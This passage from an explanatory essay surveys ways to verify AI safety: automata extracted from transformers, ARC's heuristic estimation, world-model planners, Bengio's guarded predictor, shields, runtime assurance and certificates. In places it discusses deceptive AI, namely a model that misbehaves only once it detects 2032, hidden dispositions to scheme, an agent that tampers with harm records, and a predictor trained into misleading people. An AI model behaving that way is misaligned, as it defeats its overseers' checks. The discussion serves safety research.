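One candidate is the weighted automaton, which has a finite number of states and a weight for every move between them. To get the probability of a text, one multiplies the weights along each path that produces it and adds the products. Agarwal and colleagues show how to derive such an automaton from a one-layer transformer. They first rewrite attention as a recurrent network. An attention head computes a weighted average, so a network that reads one token at a time can keep running totals for the numerator and denominator and divide at the end.

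The next step uses a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending. Each entry is the model's output for the two joined together. The number of states the automaton needs equals the rank of the table, which is the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the others. For example, suppose a model writes only the letter a, and stops with probability ½ before each letter. A text of n letters then has probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, so every row is half the row above it, the rank is 1, and the automaton needs only one state.

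For a real vocabulary, the table is too large to be practical. With 100,000 tokens, and beginnings and endings of up to two tokens each, it has about 10²⁰ entries. Filling it in means running the model on every text of up to four tokens, and those same runs could be used to check the safety rule on those texts directly. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the computation required grows exponentially, and they haven't tried the method on a real transformer.

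Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, work with programs in C-RASP, a small language that other researchers designed to express what transformers can learn. Its main operation is to count how often something has been true so far. A program that recognises balanced brackets, for example, needs only a few lines:

```
L = number of "[" so far
R = number of "]" so far
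V = (R > L)
accept if V has never been true and L = R
```

Jiang and colleagues translate these C-RASP programs into Lustre, a language for the control software of embedded systems that has good automatic checkers. The checkers can show that two programs accept the same texts, or that one accepts only texts that the other accepts. No method can do this for all C-RASP programs, because the general problem is undecidable, but on the benchmarks, finding and verifying each program took at most five minutes.

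Jiang and colleagues, however, find these programs by searching for ones that fit a set of examples, not by translating a trained network, because existing translations from transformers to programs work only for idealised transformers. They verify the program they find but don't prove that any particular network follows it. A transformer trained on the same examples might behave differently on a text that wasn't among them.

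### Estimating instead of proving

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, funded the work on compact proofs and concluded from it that provable guarantees for large neural networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that "the notion of proof is too strict", because a proof must allow for every way in which the parts of a network might interact, including accidental interactions that have nothing to do with its behaviour. Ruling these out requires proving that there is no hidden pattern, which is notoriously difficult. For instance, nobody has managed to prove that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although everyone expects this because nothing suggests otherwise.

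ARC wants to permit the kind of reasoning that people use about π. A heuristic explanation gives a best estimate by assuming that there are no patterns except those someone has pointed out. It is defeasible, meaning the estimate may change when someone points out another pattern. For the model that finds the largest of four numbers, ARC produced a heuristic explanation that follows roughly the same reasoning as the cubic proof but approximates the errors instead of taking the worst case. Its estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds did.

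ARC scores an explanation by adding the number of bits needed to specify it to the number of bits of surprise it leaves, and a lower total is better. ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, which outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. Without any explanation, that is as surprising as 256 coins all landing heads, or 256 bits. Pointing out that the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs, takes 1 bit and reduces the total to about 107. The full explanation is that the bottom half of the circuit computes the opposite of the top half, so one of them is always TRUE. It takes 23 bits to specify and leaves no surprise. Here the best explanation is also a proof, but ARC doesn't expect that in general.

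In 2025 ARC adopted a more concrete goal, which its *Competing with sampling* describes as outperforming random sampling at understanding what neural networks output. The main result so far is by Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026). Their *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* gives a method for estimating the average output of an MLP (a plain feedforward network) when the inputs follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). The method does this without running the network on any input.

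For example, the small network from the discussion of bound propagation outputs ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). If x₁ and x₂ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, then their sum and difference are both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 2. The average of a ReLU applied to such a value is 1/√π, so the network's average output is 2/√π, or about 1.13. In a deeper network the values are no longer exactly normal. The method therefore tracks more than the means and covariances, which are the first two kinds of cumulant. It also tracks higher cumulants, which measure how far a distribution departs from the normal.

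Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a typical error of ε in a network of width n. Wu and colleagues prove that their method takes time proportional to n/ε² when ε is small enough. This result holds on average over networks with random weights, a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions. In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling.

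The results on rare events matter more for safety. Using about as much computation as running a network on 5,695 inputs, Wu and colleagues' method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 to within about 30%. Sampling with the same amount of computation would have produced such an event in about one attempt in a hundred, and given an estimate of zero in the rest.

All of this is for networks with random weights, before any training. A trained network is full of structure, and an estimator has to account for that structure to be accurate. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) describes a plan to monitor training, record structure as it appears in the weights and pass it to the estimator. Researchers would then estimate the probability that the model does something catastrophic, and train the model to reduce that estimate. They need to monitor training because most cryptographers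 believe a finished program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code beyond its inputs and outputs. According to the same post, ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and using it in this way.

In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano (2026), who came back to lead the organisation that year, writes that every computational phenomenon very likely has a good explanation. He gives less than even odds that finding one for a neural network is not much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there's a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

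### What the explanation leaves out

An explanation of 99% of a language model's behaviour may leave out only harmless noise, or it may leave out the model's response to the one request that matters. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton of ARC considers a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. A description fitted to the model's behaviour before then could omit this change.

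Averages can easily hide such cases. A proof that the toy transformer gets at least 95.3% of its inputs right allows almost 790,000 wrong answers, although the true number is about 13,000. Someone could run the toy model on every input the proof didn't cover, but nobody can do that for a language model. Automata have a similar weakness, because Agarwal and colleagues measure the gap between model and automaton by summing the differences in probability over all texts. If that total is 0.01, the automaton might never reveal a password while the model reveals it 0.5% of the time.

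A proof of a worst-case bound assumes that anything unexplained is as harmful as possible, so the bound may be useless but won't give false reassurance. A heuristic estimate assumes that anything unexplained contains no pattern, so it stays informative but may be badly wrong about a danger nobody has noticed. Unless the search for structure is very thorough, ARC's heuristic approach gives up the protection against false reassurance that makes a proof valuable against a deceptive model.

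*Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, by a former ARC researcher, casts doubt on whether the search for explanations would cover the parts of a model that matter for safety. ARC hopes to find explanations by optimisation, much as training finds the model. An optimiser searching for the best explanation of why a model performs well will focus on whatever improves performance, so it may miss a disposition to scheme that has never affected performance.

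ARC's accounting of surprise suggests a partial answer. In principle, we can compare an explanation's total surprise, including the bits needed to specify the explanation, with the amount of optimisation that went into the network. If they match, there's no reason to expect a better explanation. If the total is much higher, the explanation may have missed something. This would work well for the 15-gate circuit, but in a model with a trillion parameters, a rule like "behave differently from 2032 onwards" might take so few bits that measurement error would hide it.

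If the description were good enough to replace the network, a company could avoid the problem by running the description instead. The company would then have a system made of explicit programs, which some researchers would rather build from the start.

### Which parts depend on the transformer

The certificates for attention heads are the most closely tied to one design. Zhang and colleagues ask which token gets the most attention, how much attention certain tokens get in total, and how widely a head spreads its attention. A state space model has no attention weights, so these questions don't apply to it. Researchers could use similar mathematics to bound its internal state, but they would first have to find out which properties of that state are worth asking about.

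A compact proof consists of a program that calculates a bound from the weights and an argument that the bound holds for any weights, and this form makes sense for every architecture. Gross and colleagues found that the same strategies worked on all 151 copies of the toy transformer and on 604 further models that handle lists of other lengths. But the arguments depend on facts about a single layer of attention, such as the one about mixtures of inputs, so a recurrent network would need new arguments. Somani's four properties could also be stated for other architectures, because they refer only to a network's parts, connections and outputs. The construction that made them provable replaces attention heads, so it would have to change for a network without them.

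A recurrent model would be easier to describe with an automaton than a transformer would. Agarwal and colleagues first convert attention into a recurrent network, and a model that is already recurrent can skip that step. Their table of beginnings and endings works for any system that assigns a number to a text, but it is equally large for every architecture.

C-RASP was made to fit transformers, including their weaknesses. It can't express the rule "the number of a's is even", which transformers have trouble learning but a recurrent network can follow with one bit of memory. Describing a recurrent model would therefore require a different language. Lustre, the language the checkers take as input, could work because it was designed for programs that update a state at each step.

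ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every architecture has a method of estimation that doesn't rely on samples and does at least as well as sampling, on average over random instances. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* applies the same approach to problems outside machine learning, such as counting the solutions of random logic puzzles. But each new kind of system has so far needed its own estimator, and ARC still lists transformers among the extensions it would like someone to work on.

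## Would a differently designed AGI be easier to check?

A developer who wants proofs can build the system out of parts that people can read, such as programs, rules and formulas, instead of looking for structure in a finished network. Machine learning is then used only where nothing else works. Most proposals of this kind still contain at least one large neural network, so how much they help with verification depends on what that network decides.

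### Networks combined with logic and programs

In a neurosymbolic system, the learned part usually turns messy input into symbols that an explicit program or set of rules can use. Suppose the purchasing agent uses a network to read and record the price from a supplier's quote, and a short program to approve the order if total unapproved spending stays within £10,000. An engineer can prove that the program never lets the recorded total exceed the limit. But if the network reads £12,000 as £1,200, the program approves the order and the company spends more than the limit, even though the proof is still valid.

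*GURU* (2026) describes a more elaborate design for uses that include orbital systems and reactors. It treats a learned world model as "one carefully bounded component" and surrounds it with symbolic verification and a gate that can refuse to act in unfamiliar situations. An engineer could prove that the system takes no action after a refusal, but could only estimate statistically how reliably the gate refuses at the right times, because the gate has to judge how closely a new situation resembles the training data.

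A developer can go further and use the network only to produce a program, as in Tegmark's addition example. The running program has no learned components, so the proof covers all of it.

Synthesising a program along with a proof that it meets its requirement works when people can state the requirement without referring to anything learned, as they can for adding numbers or compressing files. They can't state "stop for pedestrians" this way, because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. A synthesised driving program would have to call a neural network to find the pedestrians, so its proof would still depend on the network's output.

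### Planners with a learned world model

Yann LeCun, who now works on this approach at his company AMI Labs, proposed in 2022 that an AI system should choose its actions by search. LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, contrasts this with agents based on language models, which in his account go straight from a situation to an action. His planner first turns its observations into an internal state s₀. A world model m predicts the state that would follow each action, and the planner searches for actions that accomplish the task without breaking any safety rules. In simplified form, it has to

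choose a₀, …, aₙ₋₁ to minimise T(sₙ)
subject to G(sₜ) ≤ 0 for every step t
where sₜ₊₁ = m(sₜ, aₜ)

T measures how far the final state is from the goal, and G is a guardrail that people fix in advance. LeCun's slides describe guardrails both as costs and as constraints. The difference matters for a proof because if the planner adds the guardrail cost to the task cost, a fast enough delivery could outweigh a collision.

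The explicit parts are the search and the form of the rules. The search is fairly easy to prove safe, because a small program can recompute the chosen plan's predicted states and reject the plan if any state breaks a rule.

The world model and the part that interprets observations are still learned. LeCun favours a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts an abstract summary of the next state instead of every pixel. This lets the model ignore unpredictable details, but training determines what the summary leaves out. It could leave out the faint reflection that reveals a glass door. The guardrail uses the same summary, so it may need another learned component to recognise a collision. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) concludes that useful visual predictions and reliable checks of physical constraints are "distinct requirements", and that a world model can supply the predictions.

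LeCun also wants planning at several levels. In his example, a traveller in a New York office plans how to get to Paris, then how to reach the airport, then how to find a taxi. Each level has its own predictions and guardrails. A safety proof for the whole trip would also have to show that a plan which is safe at one level stays safe when the level below carries it out.

Researchers have built parts of this. V-JEPA 2 learned from a million hours of video, and its developers used it to plan the movements of real robots without training it on those tasks. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) calls the performance of earlier JEPA planners "promising yet still limited". *VJEPA* (2026) notes that LeCun's 2022 blueprint specified no training objective and that the planners built since predict a single future for each action. Limiting the probability of harm requires a probability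 distribution over possible futures, which *VJEPA* tries to supply.

Some theorems do cover the learned part. According to *GURU*, recent work proves that one kind of JEPA recovers the true hidden variables of a system whose rules never change and whose random disturbances are additive. Few environments that a general system would work in meet these conditions.

### What a correct search is worth

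Suppose a warehouse robot's planner is proven to return only plans that obey the safety rules in every predicted state. The robot's world model is wrong in 1% of states, and the robot takes 100 steps. The proof applies to the real warehouse only until the robot reaches a state where the model is wrong.

Assume that each step has a 1% chance of reaching such a state, independently of the others. The chance of avoiding them all is then

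0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366

so the guarantee survives the whole journey only about 37% of the time. To raise this to 99%, the error rate would have to fall to about one state in 10,000.

Independence is a strong assumption, and the answer changes completely without it:

| How the errors occur | Chance that the guarantee survives 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Independently, 1% at each step | 36.6% |
| All together, in 1% of journeys (a miscalibrated camera, for example) | 99% |
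| Exactly once in every journey, at a random step | 0% |
| Independently, but the search raises the rate to 10% at each step | 0.003% |

Any given step has a 1% chance of error in each of the first three rows, so we can infer almost nothing about the journey from that figure alone.

The last row is the most worrying for a planner, because its search can favour the states where the model is wrong. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) warns that optimising against an overconfident model can lead to "false treasures" that exist only in the model. Suppose the robot compares 1,000 routes of similar length, and in ten of them the model omits a shelf that blocks a shortcut. Those ten look shortest, so the planner always picks one of them, even though the model is wrong about only 1% of the routes.

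The formula (1 − ε)ⁿ from the Guaranteed Safe AI paper still works when errors at different steps aren't independent, as long as ε is an upper limit on the chance of error at each step, whatever has happened before and whatever the planner chooses. But a developer can't get that ε by testing the model on randomly chosen states. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) makes a related point in its title, and cites earlier work in which models with lower prediction error sometimes gave worse control.

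These figures apply to the guarantee, not to the accident rate. If only one wrong state in a hundred leads to a collision, the robot in the first row still finishes 99% of its journeys safely. It can also replan after every step, which corrects many errors before they matter, but not those whose first consequence is a collision.

### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to separate prediction from action. His Scientist AI would estimate how likely statements are to be true, including statements about the harm an action might cause, and it would have no goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues describe one component that generates theories about causes and effects to explain the data, and another that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. An ordinary agent could then propose an action, such as installing a software patch (an example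 from *AI Safety*, 2026), and a separate program would block it if the predicted risk was too high.

The theories and the blocking rule are explicit, but neural networks still generate the theories and calculate the answers. The main protection against false treasures is that the system keeps every plausible theory, weighted by its probability, instead of trusting the best one.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, had already proved a bound for this kind of guardrail. They compare it to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. If the committee always acts on its most pessimistic member's estimate of the risk, it never underestimates the danger. To stop absurd theories from blocking everything, the method ranks theories by their probability given the data. A theory keeps its veto if its probability is at least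 α times the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step

true risk ≤ the highest risk predicted by any theory with a veto

provided that α is less than δ times the probability that the true theory had before any data arrived.

For example, three theories might start out equally likely and, after some data, have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Under these theories, the risk of an action is 0.1%, 1% and 40% respectively. With α = 0.05, the third theory still counts towards the bound on the risk, so the bound is 40%, and the theorem applies with probability at least 85%. With α = 0.2, the third theory no longer counts and the bound falls to 1%, but the probability that the theorem applies is only guaranteed to be at least 40%.

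With realistic theories, the system has to be much more cautious. Bengio's design gives a theory a starting probability that halves with every extra bit needed to write it down. If the true theory takes 1,000 bits, α must be below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and a rival theory can block an action until the data make it more than 10³⁰⁰ times less likely than the theories ranked above it. A second bound avoids this when the observations are independent, but it holds only after enough data, and the theorem doesn't specify how much.

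Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms, which explodes if a payout is too high. The player has up to 25 turns and must learn which of 1,024 possible payout patterns is the true one. When α was close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, and when α was close to 1, the machine often exploded. Even a guardrail that knew the true pattern allowed many explosions when it accepted a 10% risk on each turn, because a 10% risk repeated over 25 turns gives a 93% chance of an explosion.

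The same paper considers an agent that tampers with the record of harm. No amount of data can distinguish the theories "harm occurred" and "someone recorded harm" until the record is wrong for the first time. A cautious guardrail would keep both theories, and could block the first attempt at tampering if one of them counted tampering as harm.

### The 2026 safety case

Those bounds assume that the system calculates its probabilities correctly, but a real Scientist AI would approximate them with a trained network, which might have learned to mislead people. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with two training rules. The first is to record most text as a claim somebody made, so that the predictor doesn't treat "Company X said its product is safe" as the same kind of evidence as a measurement. The second is never to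 reward the predictor for what happens after people use its answers.

They call a predictor dangerous if using it, even behind its guardrail, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount. Their main theorem is

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

Suppose randomly initialised predictors are grouped by their training error. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

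The theorem follows in a few lines from the definitions, so its usefulness depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm requires many coordinated errors, which nothing in training should favour. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot must misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users before serious harm occurs. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, only one predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ makes them all.

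This number is meant as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't require errors to be independent. But the example has the same weakness as the warehouse robot example. One mistaken belief, such as that it is harmless for lonely users to depend on a chatbot, could cause all 10,000 errors. The share of dangerous predictors might then be close to 1%.

According to the paper, neither C nor R can be calculated directly in practice. Testers could disprove a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar training error, but finding none wouldn't prove the claim. The argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor. It measures harm according to the best conclusions one could draw from the data, and those conclusions may miss a hazard.

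*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from LawZero, the non-profit where Bengio leads the research, accurately describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions. Nobody has yet built the full system. The 2026 paper gives requirements for the program that separates claims from facts, but no finished algorithm. Later in July, LawZero (2026) announced that it would use computing power donated by Nvidia to train and evaluate core components at scale.

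### Designs that would be harder to check

Some possible successors to today's models have fewer explicit parts. Models that reason in hidden states leave no readable steps to check, and some of those that Zhu and colleagues survey also run for a variable number of steps, for example by looping until their internal state almost stops changing. A verifier can't treat such a model as a network of fixed depth unless the developer caps the number of loops. Text diffusion models revise a whole text repeatedly and can change early words late in the process. BEAVER's method of extending a response one token at a time doesn't fit them, because no part of the text is final until the end.

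Neuromorphic chips imitate neurons by exchanging brief pulses. In analogue versions, the strength of a connection is a physical quantity that differs slightly between chips and can drift with temperature. Two chips with the same program may therefore compute different functions, and a proof would have to cover the whole range of variation. Digital versions avoid this problem, but a verifier still has to track when each pulse arrives.

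A brain emulation would be a simulation of one person's brain. Its explicit part would be the simulator, and engineers might prove that the simulator solves its equations accurately, but that proof would not show what the emulated person would choose to do. Everything that determines those choices would be in a brain that nobody designed and that would keep learning as it ran. The data would also be hard to handle, because a whole brain mapped in as much detail as Google's map of a millionth of a brain would take up about 1.4 million petabytes. A spending limit would apply to an emulation just as it would to any other agent, but a proof about its intentions seems further away than for any other design here.

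### Less capable, or too late?

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says he would gladly use explicit software wherever it beats machine learning, but he expects that some tasks will still need machine learning and that people will have to deal with its risks there. He also thinks that an AI which only answers questions won't stay that way, because someone will ask it for the best action, written as robot commands, and use a simple loop to turn it into an agent. Bengio's 2025 paper accepts that users could do this to a Scientist AI. It proposes using a second copy as a guardrail, and adds that technical measures won't be enough without laws and treaties.

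The record so far partly supports the objection. The same paper concedes that systems with explicit world models have done best in games, where the rules are known, and generally worse where the model has to be learned. It also says that, as far as its authors know, nobody has tried the necessary probabilistic methods at the scale of frontier models.

LeCun argues that planners will be more capable than language models, at least in the physical world. He calculates that a four-year-old has taken in about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, slightly more than the text used to train a typical large language model. If he is right, companies will switch to planners even without a safety reason to do so. But those planners will have learned, abstract world models. In his slides, he says a world model should not be a simulator or a digital twin, which are the kinds engineers can most easily inspect,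 so the planners he expects to be more competitive would lose some of what could make them checkable.

Bengio's group argues that a Scientist AI need not be less capable than a language model, because it could use the same architectures, data and computing power and keep the information needed to predict text. They note in their 2026 paper that they haven't tested this. Because the full design could arrive too late, they plan to start with a guardrail made by fine-tuning an existing frontier model, which is feasible much sooner. However, this guardrail may keep the human-like tendencies that the full design is meant to avoid.

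A better reply is that people could verify narrower systems produced by the general one, instead of the general system itself. In June 2025, the British programme that Ammann now directs invited proposals for a secure facility in which contained frontier models would produce narrower AI applications, each with a mathematical guarantee for its intended use. The general model could then be as capable and opaque as its developers liked, and a late start would matter less, since every improvement in general models would speed up the work. ARIA cancelled the competition because of the rapid progress of general models. That reason fits this argument, but the cancellation means that the programme never tested it as planned.

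The narrow products can have a smaller learned part, or none. An ordinary program with an explicit specification has no learned part left by the time anyone uses it. A small neural controller still has one, but verifiers can often check it, as they did for every aircraft collision-avoidance problem in the 2026 competition. The planners and the Scientist AI also keep a learned part, but they use it to predict the consequences of actions instead of to choose actions. This can still be an improvement, because people can compare predictions with what happens.

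A company could get a verified program this way for adding up invoices, but not for negotiating with suppliers, because nobody can write down what a good negotiation is. An AI would have to be able to do that kind of work to be general.

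## Can a guarantee hold whatever system is inside?

A company can keep its purchasing agent within budget without understanding how the agent negotiates. If the payment software refuses every order that would take unapproved spending above £10,000, the limit holds whether the agent is a transformer, a planner or a brain emulation. The proof of this limit covers every order that any agent could place, so it doesn't depend on how the agent behaves.

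To put this in general terms, let s be the state of the surroundings, a the action that the AI system proposes, and g(s, a) the action that the checking software lets through. The claim to prove is

for every s in W and every a: every state that can follow s under g(s, a) is also in W

where W is a set of states in which no rule has been broken. By induction, a system that starts in W stays there forever. The function f from the basic query doesn't appear, so the proof still applies after somebody replaces the AI with one of a different architecture, and nobody has to compute bounds through its layers. The work goes into finding W and g. Formal methods and control theory (the mathematics of steering machines) both offer ways to do this.

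### Computing a shield

For the spending limit, W is every state in which unapproved spending is at most £10,000, because the software can always refuse the next order. Other rules require action long before the danger. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff. Forbidding the car from entering the last metre before the edge is useless if it can no longer stop, so W must exclude every state from which the fall is unavoidable.

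They find W by solving a safety game. In each round, the system picks an action and the environment picks any outcome that a model of the environment allows. The system wins if it never enters an unsafe state. The winning region is the set of states from which the system can win however the environment plays. A shield is a component that replaces any action that could lead out of the winning region, and it is computed from this game.

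Take a tank that must stay at or below level 10. Each minute, opening the inlet valve adds 1 or 2 to the level, and shutting it removes 0 or 1. To find the winning region, start with levels 0 to 10 and delete any level at which neither action is certain to keep the tank within the levels that remain. Here there is nothing to delete, because shutting the valve never raises the level. The shield then follows from checking each action:

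| Level now | After opening | After shutting | Shield allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or below | 10 at most | 8 at most | Both |
| 9 | 10 or 11 | 8 or 9 | Shutting only |
| 10 | 11 or 12 | 9 or 10 | Shutting only |

So the shield forbids opening the valve at level 9 or above.

The deletions start to matter if the valve, once open, must stay open for three minutes. The state must now include how many compulsory minutes remain. With one left, level 9 is lost, because the tank may reach 11. With two left, level 7 is lost, because the tank may reach 9 with one minute left. Opening the valve at level 5 may bring the tank to 7 with two minutes left, so the shield forbids opening at 5 or above. Alshiekh and colleagues solved a larger version with 602 game states, in which a 100-litre tank must neither overflow nor run dry. Their shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than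 93 litres.

Such a shield provably enforces its rule in every environment that fits the model. It also provably interferes as little as possible, meaning it blocks an action only if some environment that fits the model could then cause a violation. The rule can be any temporal-logic formula whose violations show up in a finite log.

A shield can also operate while the AI system is still learning, but if it silently replaces unsafe actions, the system may keep choosing them because it never experiences their consequences. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore say the shield has to stay on after training. The guarantee covers the AI and the shield together, and without the shield, the AI may choose unsafe actions more often than one trained without a shield.

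The amount of computation needed to build a shield depends on the model of the environment, not on the size of the AI. Ten connected tanks with 11 levels each have about 26 billion combined states to search, but the model can leave out anything that doesn't affect the rule. Shields are still uncommon in practice. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to a lack of tools that work with standard training software, and offers one.

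### Allowing a small risk

The tank's shield blocks opening the valve at level 9 even if the valve adds 2 only once in a million times. If almost every action has some chance of ending badly, a shield this strict would block almost every action. The natural remedy is to allow actions whose probability of harm is small enough.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that once the permitted probability of a safety violation is above zero, no shield can in general keep every agent within the limit without interfering with some agents that already obey it. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model that gives the probability of each outcome of each action.

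Their proof uses a tiny example, which we can picture as a robot that enters the left or right corridor depending on a coin toss. Each corridor has a safe door and a dangerous door that always leads to a crash, and the rule allows a crash probability of at most 50%. A robot that picks the dangerous door in only one corridor obeys the rule, but a robot that picks it in both always crashes. When a robot in the left corridor picks the dangerous door, the correct decision depends on what it would have done in the other corridor, which this run doesn't reveal.

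Heck and colleagues therefore give up some permissiveness. They start with the strictest shield and also permit choices found in the agent's logs, as long as the worst combination of permitted choices stays within the limit. In a simulation of a delivery drone that could crash into other drones, the strict shield allowed 21% of the choices of an agent that ignored safety. The new shield allowed 66% when the limit on the crash probability was 20%, but only 22% when the limit was 1%. For an agent trained to be cautious, the strict shield allowed 55% of choices, and the new one allowed 83% with the 1% limit. The new shield seems most useful around an agent that is already fairly safe.

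Older probabilistic shields evaluate each action separately and have no such guarantee. In a power-management simulation, one of these shields allowed every action the agent took, so the agent had a 48% chance of reaching the forbidden state when the limit was 1%.

### A backup that can take over

Runtime assurance, a method from control engineering, doesn't require a list of all the winning states. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes its usual form. A main controller, which can be any system, does the job, while a backup controller that is simple enough to verify only keeps things safe. Before each command from the main controller takes effect, a monitor checks whether the backup could still prevent a violation afterwards. If it couldn't, the monitor discards the command and the backup takes over.

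Hobbs and colleagues use the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything, so it has broken no rule, but it isn't safe. A car with speed v and braking deceleration b needs a distance of

v² / (2b)

to stop. At 100 miles per hour (about 45 metres per second) and with a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, that is about 127 metres. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car can cover another 4.5 metres between checks, so the brakes have to take over with at least 131 metres left, or slightly more if the main controller might be accelerating. The calculation needs the car's greatest possible acceleration but nothing else about whoever or whatever is driving.

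The main controller can even be a person, and the engineers of the safety system don't need to verify anything about that person's brain. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

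Hobbs and colleagues point out that a more complex main controller does not make the monitor and backup harder to verify, and that they don't need to be verified again when the main controller changes. This is about as close as any existing method comes to a safety proof that still holds when the architecture changes. Ammann lists such systems, with the main controller, monitor and backup certified as a whole, among the possible applications of the British programme.

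The method does need a backup that works from any state the main controller may have reached. For a car, the backup can be to stop, and for a purchasing agent, it can be to place no more orders. But if an AI is halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new database, stopping may itself do harm. Someone would then have to design and verify a backup that could finish the job or undo it. This gets harder as the AI takes on more kinds of work, even though the guarantee still doesn't depend on the AI's internals.

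### Certificates for random systems

Many systems are too random for any backup to work every time. A probabilistic certificate limits the chance that such a system ever reaches an unsafe state. It is a function V that gives each state a number and meets these conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From any state, the expected value of V after the next step is no higher than its value now.

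*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "supermartingale certificates" for a broader family that includes these. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most V(s₀), the value of V at the start. If V starts at 0.02, the chance is at most 2%, however long the system runs.

The reason is the same as for a gambler who can't borrow and never gets a bet with a positive expected profit. She arrives with £2 and goes home if she ever reaches £100. If her probability of reaching £100 is p, she leaves with at least 100p pounds on average. That average can't exceed the £2 she brought, so p is at most 2%. This result is called Ville's inequality.

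Suppose a pump is emptying the tank during rain. Each minute, the level falls by 1 with probability 2/3 and rises by 1 with probability 1/3, and the job ends when the tank is empty. Level 11 is unsafe. A suitable certificate is

V(level) = 2^(level − 11)

which equals 1 at level 11. When the level rises, V doubles, and when it falls, V halves, so its expected value after a minute is ⅓ × 2V + ⅔ × ½V = V. From level 5, V starts at 2⁻⁶, so the chance of an overflow is at most 1.56%. The exact figure is 1.51%. Commercial aviation sets its standard for "extremely improbable" failures at one in a billion, according to Hobbs and colleagues, and to meet that here the job would have to start 30 levels below the unsafe one.

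The certificate fails if rain can refill the tank after the job is done. Water at level 0 can then only stay there or rise, so the expected value of V goes up. The certificate should fail here, because a tank left like that forever will eventually overflow.

So far the AI system has played no part. If it chooses actions, a guarantee that doesn't depend on its architecture needs the condition on expected values to hold for all of them:

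for every state s and every action a: E[V(next state) | s, a] ≤ V(s)

A shield can block actions that fail this test, provided at least one action always passes. The bound then applies to any AI behind the shield.

### How large a system can have a certificate

Nobody can guess a suitable V for most real systems, so researchers increasingly train neural networks or ask language models to find one. A separate program checks this certificate, so it doesn't matter where it came from.

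Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, give an example for a system without randomness, where such a function is usually known as a barrier certificate. The state is a point (x₁, x₂) that starts within 0.6 of the origin, and the unsafe region is a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). A language model proposed

B = 1 − x₁² − x₂²

which is positive inside a circle of radius 1 around the origin and negative outside it. The starting points all lie inside the circle and the unsafe region lies outside. Proof software then established that everywhere on the circle the system moves inwards, so the point can never leave.

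This certificate covers only one controller, because the language model also proposed the controller and the inward movement depends on it. Cao and colleagues generally handle controllers this way. If a company replaced the controller, it could keep the circle but would have to prove the inward movement again.

*LLM2Cert* certified 81 of 105 benchmark systems. Earlier tools could attempt 51 of these and together certified 19, but only 11 of those certificates met the exact conditions, without approximations such as ignoring a small region around the target. *LLM2Cert* certified 40 of the same 51. Most of the systems are small, though. Only 25 of the 105 have five or more state variables, and the researchers had to extend or create most of those because existing benchmarks contain so few.

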